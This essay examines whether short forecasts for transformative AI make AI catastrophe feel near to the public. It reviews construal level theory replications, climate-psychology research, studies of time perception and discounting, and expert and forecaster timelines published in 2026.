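# Do short AI timelines make AI catastrophe feel near?

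## The claim that near dates make a danger feel close

In autumn 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 1% named technology. The form of the questions probably explains some of the gap, since Quinnipiac asked about AI directly and Gallup let people list problems of their own choosing. Even so, the gap is very wide for something that most people, when asked, consider a possible threat to human survival.

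Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many timelines (forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive) put it only a few years off, and an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, could follow soon after. Climate psychologists have long argued that people put off worrying about climate change partly because the worst of it seems far away in time. If they are right, people should be less likely to put off worrying about a danger that is only a few years away.

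This intuitive claim relies on a social psychology theory that is not about worry, and on climate research in which time was only one of several factors.

### Construal level theory

Psychological distance is how far an event seems from oneself, here and now. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) describes four kinds. An event can be distant in time (a flood in 2070), in space (one on another continent), socially (one that strikes strangers) or in hypotheticality, meaning how unlikely or imaginary it seems (one that may never come).

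A construal is the mental picture a person forms of an event. An abstract, or high-level, construal keeps the gist and purpose of the event and leaves out the setting, while a concrete, or low-level, construal is full of particulars. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

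The theory's core claim is that people picture distant things abstractly and near things concretely, whichever kind of distance is involved. Trope and Liberman add that thinking abstractly also makes things seem further off. They also hold that people link the four distances, so something far off in time should tend to seem less likely and more like other people's concern.

Suppose only the date of an event changes. A person who expects transformative AI in forty years might picture only "machines taking over". If the same person is told to expect it in three years, they should start to picture details, such as a named company, a system that stops obeying its operators, and what happens to their children's school. The nearer date might also make the event seem more likely and closer to their own life.

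That is a prediction only about how people picture an event. To conclude that they will also worry more, one has to assume that concrete pictures stir more emotion than abstract ones, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

The prediction about pictures is itself somewhat doubtful. In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine everyday activities happening either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete option was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, and the effect was large (d = 0.92, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation).

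Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested all four kinds of distance on 11,775 participants. The effect of time shrank to d = 0.08. People chose the abstract description for an average of 9.41 out of 19 activities when they imagined next year and 9.09 when they imagined tomorrow. Distance in space and in likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer.

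The dates did feel different, however. Calderon and colleagues asked participants from the other three experiments how close "tomorrow" or "next year" felt, and the ratings differed by d = 0.98. So changing the date had a large effect on felt distance (how far off something seems to a person) but barely affected abstraction.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory against the replication, points to inattentive participants, translations that lost the original meaning, and weak or confusing manipulations. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did change construal. The complaint about inattention is weak, since Calderon and colleagues found the same d of 0.08 after dropping the roughly one-fifth of participants who misremembered which date they were asked to imagine. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025),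 a conference talk, reported that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies failed to replicate with samples two and a half times the original size.

None of these tests involved a catastrophe, and a year is a short delay by the standards of climate change. Dates may still affect how people picture large dangers, even though they don't affect how people picture locking a door. But anyone who cites construal level theory to argue that a near date makes AI risk vivid is relying on the weakest part of the theory's evidence.

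### Distance in time and weak concern about climate change

The psychologist Elke Weber gives the fullest version of the climate argument in a review, *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Weber set out to explain why ordinary people were so much calmer about global warming than climate scientists were. She argues that people take precautions when they feel at risk, and that a calculation showing they are at risk is a poor substitute for that feeling.

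People acquire the feeling more strongly from personal experience, usually repeated, than from descriptions in the form of statistics, usually from experts. The two can lead to quite different choices even when the facts are the same, as Weber and two colleagues had shown with decks of cards. One deck always paid $9, and the other paid $10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Of the people who learned this by drawing cards themselves, 24% chose the certain $9, compared with 72% of those who saw the odds on a pie chart. People who learn from experience tend to give a rare bad outcome little weight until it happens to them, and in 2006 few Americans had been through anything they would blame on global warming.

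Time is a second obstacle, and Weber applies construal level theory to it directly. People picture coastal flooding 30 or 50 years from now in abstract terms, and a hurricane due tomorrow in concrete ones. Weber argues that abstract pictures lack, "essentially by definition", the concrete associations that set off emotion. This extra assumption links the theory's claim about how people picture events to a claim about how much they worry. Weber bases it on what abstraction means, and in that passage cites no experiment that changed a date and then measured worry.

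Weber also considers a rival account based on discounting, the habit of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. People discount steeply between now and a year from now, and much less between five years and six. Psychologists often describe this with a hyperbolic curve, in which a cost of size A that lies D years away has the present weight

A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1, purely for illustration, a cost of 100 has a weight of 50 if it comes in a year, about 17 if it comes in five and about 3 if it comes in thirty. Moving a catastrophe from thirty years away to five would then multiply its weight by five and still leave it far below the weight of something happening today. Weber regards such curves as mostly a restatement of the problem. They describe how people treat delay without explaining why.

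Weber thought one of the promising remedies was to make future events more concrete and move them "closer in time and space". People now hope the same remedy will work for AI. But a short timeline removes only one of Weber's two obstacles. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people can know about one only from descriptions, even if the forecast date is next year.

Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) made a similar case the same year in *If Only Gay Sex Caused Global Warming*, a column for the *Los Angeles Times*. He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, offend people's moral sense, are immediate, and come on abruptly, since a slow change might go unnoticed. Terrorism, he argued, has all four features, and global warming has none.

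Immediacy is the feature that matters for timelines, and Gilbert defines it very strictly. The main example is a baseball flying at someone's face, which people duck within milliseconds. Gilbert argues that global warming fails to alarm people because they see it as a threat to their future rather than to the present day. By that standard, an AI catastrophe forecast for 2030 isn't immediate either. Gilbert accepts that people can act on foresight, as when they floss or save for retirement, but considers this ability newer and less reliable than ducking. Gilbert's column argues from evolution and doesn't include measurements of how near a date must be to count as immediate.

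A few years later, *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) reported a British survey that covered all four kinds of distance. Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people aged 15 and over across England, Scotland and Wales between January and March 2010, using quotas to match the sample to the population. The only question about time was when Britain would start feeling the effects of climate change. Respondents could say that it already was, pick one of several periods from the next 10 years to more than a century away, or answer "never".

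The most common answer, chosen by 41%, was that the effects had already arrived. Very few people said they were more than 50 years away or would never come. This fits poorly with the idea that people neglected climate change because it seemed remote in time, since it did not seem remote to a large part of the British public. Answers about other kinds of distance were mixed. About 53% expected their own area to be affected, while 46% agreed that climate change would mostly affect developing countries.

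People who gave earlier dates were more concerned, even after Spence and colleagues controlled for the other kinds of distance. People also worried more if they expected effects on their own area or on people like themselves, and if they were more certain that climate change was real. Time and the other distance measures together explained about 54% of the differences in concern between people.

Spence and colleagues warn that data like these, from a single round of interviews, cannot establish whether nearness creates concern. Concerned people may pay more attention to climate news and so notice effects that others miss. Or, as the researchers suggest, people who expect very large impacts may for that reason both expect them to reach their own area and be more concerned. The time question is also ambiguous, because somebody who answers "never" doubts that the effects will happen at all,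 which is a different kind of distance than expecting them at a late date.

In one result that pointed the other way, people who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more prepared to cut their own energy use, although they were no more concerned. Spence and colleagues connect this to construal level theory's claim, which the popular version leaves out, that distance can help people act on their core values by removing distracting details. If so, someone who cares about humanity's survival might act on that concern more readily when the danger seems far off. Researchers still dispute whether making climate change feel nearer causes people to care or do more about it, and *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as highly inconsistent.

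### The argument for AI in five premises

Research on how people think about human extinction is much newer than research on climate attitudes. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, listed as an open question whether psychological distance puts people in a different frame of mind when they think about the long-term future. The expectation that short timelines will make AI catastrophe feel near therefore rests mostly on an analogy with climate. The full argument has five premises.

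1. **Forecasts of transformative AI are short.** Credible forecasters put it years away and not decades. Evidence against this would be a typical forecast date well past mid-century, or forecasts so spread out that "a few years" describes only one camp.

2. **People hear these forecasts and believe them.** A person can fail to do either. Polls in which most people have no date in mind, or give a much later one than the forecasters do, would count against the premise. So would experiments in which people read a short forecast and hardly change their own.

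3. **A believed near date shortens felt distance.** The number of years to the forecast date is calendar distance, and it need not match how far off the event feels. If people who expect transformative AI in five years rate it as no closer than people who expect it in thirty, this premise is false. "Tomorrow" and "next year" clearly feel different, but it doesn't follow that 2030 and 2050 do.

4. **Shorter felt distance raises worry.** Worry here means the emotion itself, as it turns up in daily life. It is distinct from judged risk, which is a person's answer when someone asks how likely or serious a danger is. An experiment that made AI catastrophe feel near and left people just as calm would be strong evidence against the premise. A survey correlation like the British one can't settle it in either direction, because worry could also be what makes the danger feel near.

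5. **Worry raises issue priority.** Issue priority is where a person places a problem when it has to compete with others. If people who worry about AI still put prices or health care first, the premise fails. It would also fail if worry is limited, as the finite pool of worry hypothesis has it, and other problems have already used it up.

From these it is supposed to follow that short timelines will push AI catastrophe up the list of public priorities.

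The argument needs all five premises, because each step depends on the one before it. Even a good forecast cannot change how near a danger feels to people who have not heard it. And if worry does not affect priorities, a near date cannot change them by making people worry more. If one premise is false, people might still come to rank AI highly, but the reason would be something other than the near date, such as losing their jobs to AI.

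A chain like this can also hold at every link and still deliver very little. The British survey has a worked example. Spence and colleagues combined their distance questions into one scale and found that each extra point of distance went with 0.727 points less concern. Each extra point of concern went with 0.596 points more preparedness to save energy. To find how much of the link between distance and preparedness ran through concern, one multiplies the two:

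−0.727 × 0.596 ≈ −0.433

The result is weaker than either step alone, and these were strong relationships by the standards of survey research. The AI argument has three such steps, from date to felt distance, from felt distance to worry, and from worry to priority. If each step halved the effect, an eighth would remain at the end, even among people who had heard and believed the forecast.

An AI timeline gives a date for a level of AI, not for a catastrophe, which may never happen. The climate analogy tends to hide this difference. Someone can be quite sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 and think it will go well. For that person, the catastrophe is close in time but still remote in the sense of being hypothetical. Construal level theory implies that a near date should also make the catastrophe seem more likely, but when Calderon and colleagues varied likelihood itself, they detected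 no difference in how abstractly people thought.

The two polls from autumn 2026 measure only one step in this chain. Gallup's 1% measures issue priority, the last step, while Quinnipiac's 73% is closer to judged risk, which is not in the chain. Neither question measured how near an AI catastrophe feels to people or how often they worry about one, so the two figures cannot show where the argument fails between the forecast and the list of national problems.

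## How a date on the calendar becomes a feeling of nearness

The third premise is that people who believe in a near date will feel that the event is near. The evidence supports a weaker version of this. Earlier dates do feel closer, but several experiments suggest that felt distance shrinks less than calendar distance, so an event ten times nearer on the calendar may feel only about five times nearer. How near an event feels also depends on how its date is worded and on the emotion a person already has about it.

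### Measuring felt distance

Psychologists have often treated how far away an event is in time and how far away it feels as the same thing. *Feeling Close* (Van Boven, Kane and colleagues, 2010) points out that many experiments on psychological distance changed only the number of days or months until an event. Such experiments cannot show whether the feeling of distance has an effect separate from that of the date.

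The simplest way to separate calendar distance from felt distance is to ask people for both. Van Boven and colleagues asked 63 students when their last or next dentist visit was, and then how distant it felt on nine-point scales, one of which ran from "feels like tomorrow" (or "yesterday") to "feels very far away". Another 84 students did the same for an event in the next three months that they were looking forward to or dreading. The correlation between the number of days and felt distance was 0.41 for the dentist and 0.20 for the other events, where 1 would be a perfect match. A wider range of dates would probably have given higher correlations, but within a few months of the present, the number of days was a poor guide to how near an event felt.

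Rating scales are weak when different people rate different dates, because each person decides what counts as "very long". Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, demonstrated this with 98 people, some of whom rated "3 h and 50 min" while others rated "2 and a half days". The first group gave much higher ratings (d = 1.49). Presumably nobody thinks four hours is longer than two days, so people who saw hours and minutes seem to have compared them with other short periods.

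The same problem affects the best evidence that dates change felt distance at all. Calderon and colleagues found a difference of d = 0.98 between ratings of "tomorrow" and "next year", but each participant rated only one of the two, on a scale from 1 (very close) to 7 (very distant). The true gap in feeling may well be larger. Still, the measured effect was the smallest of the four in the study. Manipulating spatial distance, social distance and likelihood changed the matching ratings by d = 1.22, 1.58 and 1.98.

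Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, asked people to show how long a future period felt by marking a line instead of choosing a number. The line was 180 millimetres long and ran from "very short" to "very long". The method relies on an older finding by the psychologist S. S. Stevens that people judge the length of lines almost in proportion to their true length. So if the marks bunch up for later dates, the cause should be people's sense of time rather than their sense of length.

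A line with a fixed end may still squeeze the longest periods together because people run out of room. Kim's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers’ Time-Related Decisions*, describes a version without a fixed end. Participants stretch a small black square on a computer screen into a bar as long as they like, scrolling sideways if it outgrows the screen.

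### How much people compress future time

Zauberman and colleagues found that felt duration grew too little as the calendar duration grew, and that each extra month added less than the one before. Kim reports a follow-up with the endless line, in which people judged periods from 3 months to 36 months. The curve that best fitted their answers was

T = 1.05 × t^0.72

where t is the calendar period and T the felt one. An exponent of 1 would mean that felt time grows in proportion to calendar time. With 0.72, three years is twelve times as long as three months but feels only about six times as long. A straight line fitted the answers less well.

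Not every measure shows this compression. Kim had undergraduates judge periods of up to 60 months on five different scales. The compression appeared with both kinds of line, but not when the students gave a number for how long each period felt. Kim suggests that people also compress large numbers, so the two distortions cancel out. That is plausible, but it means the estimate of compression depends on trusting lines more than numbers.

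Psychonomic Society's *How long till today’s cigarette will make me ill?* describes a conflicting result. Camila Agostino and colleagues also asked people to mark periods of 3 to 36 months on a line, and participants knew the full range of periods beforehand. On average, the distances they marked grew roughly in proportion to calendar time, but individuals differed considerably, with some compressing later dates and others stretching them. The exponent of 0.72 is therefore better read as one estimate than as a constant of human psychology.

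A logarithm gives a convenient model for people who do compress. Let t be the number of years until an event, and let a set how strongly a person compresses the future. Felt distance is then

s(t) = (1/a) ln(1 + at)

Close to the present, s(t) is almost equal to t. Each later year adds less to s(t) than the one before, because the slope of the curve is 1/(1 + at).

Now suppose that the person discounts at a constant rate over felt time, so that every felt year reduces the weight of an event by the same proportion. If that rate is also a, the weight of an event t years away is

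e^(−a × s(t)) = e^(−ln(1 + at)) = 1/(1 + at)

This is the hyperbolic curve that Weber discussed, with a in place of k. Compressed time would supply the explanation that Weber found missing. The person is equally impatient about every felt year, but distant calendar years feel shorter, so each reduces the weight by less.

Kim describes a test of this idea. Participants said how much they would want for waiting between 3 and 36 months for a $75 gift certificate. Their discount rates fell significantly in 6 of the 11 steps from one delay to the next when calculated over calendar time, but in only 2 when calculated over each person's own felt time. Using felt time therefore removed most of the apparent change in impatience.

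The table below applies the logarithmic model to forecasts, with *a* = 0.1 per year. That value is illustrative, and no experiment has measured it for AI.

| Years until the event | Felt distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.9 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

If a forecast moves from 30 years away to 3, calendar distance falls by a factor of 10 and felt distance by a factor of 5.3. Kim's power curve gives almost the same factor (10^0.72 is about 5.2), although it comes from periods of three years or less and may not hold for thirty. The weight rises about threefold, from 0.25 to 0.77. No forecast could raise it more than fourfold from its 30-year level, because an event today has a weight of 1.

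Moving a forecast from 30 years to 10 doubles the weight, while moving it from 5 years to 3 raises it by only about 15%. On this model, the public would hardly feel the difference between forecasts that transformative AI will arrive in 2029 and in 2031, though forecasters argue over it. But the weights come from a theory about money, and people may not weigh a future catastrophe the way they weigh a future gift certificate.

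People's sensitivity to time is also easy to change. In *Fragility of Time*, Ebert and Prelec (2007) increased it by having the same person compare several delays, by telling people to pay attention to time, and by showing duration visually. Time pressure reduced it. Greater sensitivity made people discount the near future less and the far future more, which would widen the gap between how much a danger three years off matters to them and how much one thirty years off does.

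If this carries over to AI, the difference between 2029 and 2056 should affect a reader who sees both dates more than it affects readers who each see only one. Someone who hurriedly reads a single forecast in a headline is in roughly the conditions where Ebert and Prelec would expect time to matter least.

### Dates, delays and units

A forecast can feel different when it gives a date instead of the equivalent delay. *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) compared choices about future outcomes when people saw a calendar date, such as "on October 17", or the matching delay, such as "in six months". People discounted the outcomes much less when they saw dates, and their discounting was much less hyperbolic. A forecast that names a year might therefore be compressed less than the table suggests.

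Other researchers have replicated this date/delay effect many times, according to Bröder and Krauß, but its cause is less clear. A date may be more concrete than a delay and bring particular events to mind, or it may seem closer. Until recently, the direct evidence that dates seem closer came mainly from two studies that compared ratings from separate groups. One was a pilot by Zauberman and colleagues with only 28 people.

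Bröder and Krauß showed 140 people pairs such as "21 days" and "January 29" and gave them six seconds to pick the shorter period, rather than asking for ratings. The date was the shorter one in half the pairs, but people picked it 63.7% of the time. A period given as a number of days had to be about 17% shorter than the wait until a date to seem equally long.

A second experiment, with 80 people, included easier comparisons and asked half of the participants to pick the longer period instead, in case people just liked choosing dates. The gap shrank to about 7%, which Bröder and Krauß consider the more trustworthy figure. It was 11% for the longest third of the periods, but the periods stated in days ran only from 10 to 129 days. Bröder and Krauß also expect that without the six-second limit, people would have time to do the subtraction and would make far fewer mistakes. A newspaper reader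 usually has that time.

The unit also affects how long a period feels, but the effect may go in either direction. Monga and Bagchi found that larger units can make the same period feel longer, according to a review by Ulkumen and Thomas (2013). One year may feel longer than 12 months because people usually measure long periods in years. But 12 months could feel longer to someone who focuses on the number, since 12 is more than 1.

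Lewis and Oyserman (2015), in *When Does the Future Begin?*, tested whether the unit of time used to describe a future event affects people's plans for it. People who thought of retirement as 10,950 days away planned to start saving about four times sooner than people who thought of it as 30 years away. When Lewis and Oyserman measured how distant the future event felt, the unit made no difference, but it did change how connected people felt to their future selves. A change of wording can therefore change what people plan to do without changing how distant the event feels, so this effect doesn't depend on the third premise.

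A period also feels longer if it crosses more boundaries between hours, months or years, according to researchers interviewed in the American Marketing Association's *How Long Does It Feel?* (2023). They argue that people treat these units as categories and see two moments in the same category as more alike. They suggest that a traveler may worry more about missing a flight that leaves just before the hour than one that leaves just after it.

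None of these experiments used a forecast about AI, so applying their results to the usual phrases about AI timelines is an inference. "Within three years" states a delay in a large unit. "By December 2029", said in December 2026, covers the same period but should feel somewhat nearer if the date/delay effect applies. Using the 7% figure, the difference would be about two and a half months out of 36, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters.

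In December 2026, "by the end of the decade" means almost the same as "within three years" if the decade ends with 2029. The phrase names an end point, which should make the event feel closer, but it gives no number, and some people will take it to include 2030. It also places the event within the present decade. If decades work like years and months, which the interview doesn't establish, "by early 2030" could feel noticeably later than "by the end of the decade" even when the dates are only weeks apart.

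The wording "by 2027" should do the most to make a forecast feel near, because it gives a date and that date is very close. But by December 2026, the phrase has become ambiguous. It could mean before 2027 begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before 2027 ends, which is almost thirteen months away. A pollster or journalist who wants people to feel a particular distance would do better to give a month.

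### Emotion makes events feel closer

Van Boven and colleagues tested whether strong emotion about an event, and not only its date, can make the event feel closer. In their first experiment, 40 students recalled an embarrassing moment at university. Half described it as if they were reliving it, and half described it in a detached way. The moment felt closer to the emotional group, which averaged 4.90 on a ten-point scale of felt distance, compared with 6.66 for the detached group.

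Future events gave similar results. Students who wrote emotionally about something they were dreading rated its distance at 3.87 out of 9, against 5.11 for those who wrote neutrally. In the dentist experiment, emotional descriptions again went with shorter felt distances. Based on the published averages, the effect in these three experiments ranges from about 0.5 to 0.85 standard deviations. That is not far below the 0.98 that separated "tomorrow" from "next year" in Calderon and colleagues' much larger sample, although small experiments like these tend to exaggerate effects.

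A fourth experiment left out the writing instructions, which might have hinted at the expected answer. Van Boven and colleagues told 50 students that in 15 minutes some of them would have to dance alone to Devo's "Whip It" while the others watched. Those who expected to dance felt more intense negative emotion and rated the dancing as closer, at 3.64 out of 10 against 4.88 for the others. The two groups gave much the same answers when asked how many minutes remained, so fear had changed how near the dancing felt but not estimates of the time left.

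The researchers then tested what happens when people can attribute their emotion to something other than the event. They told 24 students that they would soon have to dance in front of a camera, and played them recordings of whale songs while they waited. Half were also told that the songs might cause anxiety. Among the others, the stronger the emotion, the closer the dance felt (a correlation of −0.82 between emotion and felt distance). This link disappeared among the students who could attribute their nerves to the songs. Their correlation was +0.43, but this was too uncertain to count as a real reversal. People seem to take their nerves as a sign that an event is near, unless they have another explanation for them.

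Twenty-four students is a very small sample for such a striking result, and emotion does not always make future periods seem shorter. Kim reports that heterosexual men who had just rated photographs of Victoria's Secret models judged all future periods to be longer than men who had rated landscapes did. The whale songs suggest a way to reconcile the two findings. Emotion may make an event feel closer only if a person attributes the emotion to that event, and the photographs had nothing to do with the periods the men were judging. Results were also mixed on whether pleasant and unpleasant emotions differ, according to *Influence of emotional valence on perceived psychological distance depends on emotional intensity* (Mei, Li and Wang, 2018).

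These experiments suggest that worry can make a danger feel near. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 but has just watched a frightening film about it might rate a catastrophe as close, while a calm engineer who expects it in 2029 might rate a catastrophe as remote. In a survey, people who feel that a catastrophe is near could therefore also report more worry, even if the date they forecast had no effect on either feeling.

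The British survey of climate attitudes partly avoids this problem, because Spence and colleagues asked when the effects would start rather than how close they felt. The dancing experiment suggests that emotion affects such estimates less than it affects feelings of closeness. But those students had just learned exactly when the dancing would begin. Nobody has that information about climate change or transformative AI, so fear can more easily influence people's estimates of the date. To find out whether nearness causes worry, researchers have to vary the forecast date at random and then measure worry.

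### Replications of construal level effects

Construal level theory predicts that a nearer event will also seem more concrete. Calderon and colleagues found almost no effect of dates on abstraction across 78 laboratories, and checked whether how near the dates felt could explain this. The difference in felt distance between "tomorrow" and "next year" varied from one laboratory to another. If feeling near makes people think concretely, laboratories where this difference was larger should also have found larger differences in abstraction, but they did not.

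The questionnaire itself seems to work, since its scores moved by d = 1.42 when researchers directly told people to think more abstractly or more concretely. Dates moved the scores very little. Of the 19 activities on the list, five showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction. The effect of time may be weak partly because the abstract descriptions sound nicer, but after Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, it rose only to d = 0.12.

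Earlier experiments were far too small to detect effects of this size. The typical one had 70 participants, but Calderon and colleagues calculate that a study needs 4,927 for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.08. Experiments that small can only produce a significant result when they overestimate the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. In a reanalysis cited by Calderon and colleagues, Maier and colleagues (2024) corrected the published literature for this bias and estimated that the average effect of distance on abstraction was near zero.

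Attempts to replicate the theory's further predictions have had mixed results. One of these predictions was that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant, because they focus on the principle rather than the circumstances. Another team had found the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four large studies meant to resolve this disagreement, which found no systematic effect of distance in time.

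Defenders of the theory think the question is still open. The critical commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* cites recent large, preregistered studies that found effects of distance. It also objects that Calderon and colleagues measured felt distance in people who were not in the experiment in question. This objection is fair, because nobody knows how near the dates felt to the people who chose the descriptions. Calderon and colleagues themselves mention a revised questionnaire that may show larger and more reliable effects of time.

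Van Boven and colleagues also found a difference between how near an event feels and how concretely people think about it. In their first experiment, embarrassing moments felt closer when people were told to describe them emotionally rather than neutrally. In a follow-up with 60 students given the same instructions, those who wrote emotionally did not report thinking about the moment in more concrete detail than those who wrote neutrally. A catastrophe could therefore come to feel near while remaining vague in people's minds. If short AI timelines do make people worry, they may have to do so without the vivid details that Weber thought were needed.

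## When experts and the public expect transformative AI

Forecasts of transformative AI published in 2026 range from early 2027 to well past 2050, depending on who made them and how they define its arrival. Americans were already giving early dates in a survey published in 2019, when they expected machines to match people at most work by about 2026. AI researchers at the time expected something similar around 2061.

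### Expert forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Metaculus, an online platform that combines many users' predictions, gives 2030 for "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). For comparison, the table includes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose results Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza summarise in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025).

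| Forecaster | Forecast made | What should arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | 2026, before November | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 (median) |
| Metaculus | 2026, before November | "General" AI | November 2030 (median) |
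| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that beat humans at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation | 2116 (50% chance) |

Forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It wouldn't need to be good at law or accounting, but they expect it to help build better AI faster, which is why they think the automation of all white-collar work could follow so soon.

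Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute used a strict definition that requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Under this definition, a single occupation that proved hard to automate could delay the arrival of AGI by years.

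The 2023 survey shows most clearly how much wording matters. The same population of researchers gave a date 69 years later when asked about occupations instead of tasks, although a machine that beats people at every task should presumably be able to do every job.

Metaculus forecasts are similarly odd. Users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which is ten months before they expect "general" AI. Adding the median gap to the median date for weakly general AI is not strictly valid, and different people answered each question. The criteria for general AI are also demanding. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio.

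### Why the forecasts differ so much

Lifland and colleagues changed their dates mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

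They then extended the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of "research taste", roughly an AI's judgement about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. An exponential projection of how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. A version of their full model that keeps only the simulations matching METR's estimate gives February 2027.

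These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August 2026, the group explained that it now forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues hope this condition will not hold, because they want companies and governments to pause or slow development. A newspaper reader who sees "2027" may take it as an unconditional prediction.

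Even people who think transformative AI could arrive in 2027 disagree about how likely that is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is later than it looks, because it depends on a condition. The experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Only then did they say when, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying gives the rough chance of agreement by each date:

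- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because median answers to two questions do not combine exactly. The panel's date may also be too late, since experts may take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) had already criticised this kind of wording in an earlier wave. It points out that the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

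The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. By 8 May, METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes, with 80% reliability. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were only slightly higher, between 3 and 4 hours. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

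This record somewhat favours the shorter timelines. But Todd scored forecasts over months, and someone who correctly predicts AI's progress on software tasks over the next 18 months can still be wrong about when AI will outperform professionals in every occupation.

Company leaders have mostly predicted early dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so by about spring 2030. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction testable and judged it unlikely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called superintelligence "in sight", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, which is too vague a claim to check.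 These leaders have an interest in making their products sound close to a breakthrough, but Todd's scores suggest that this has distorted their short-range forecasts less than one might expect.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most expert forecasts fell far short of what the leaders were warning about. Disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, so a typical expert does not hold a firm date that the others reject. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

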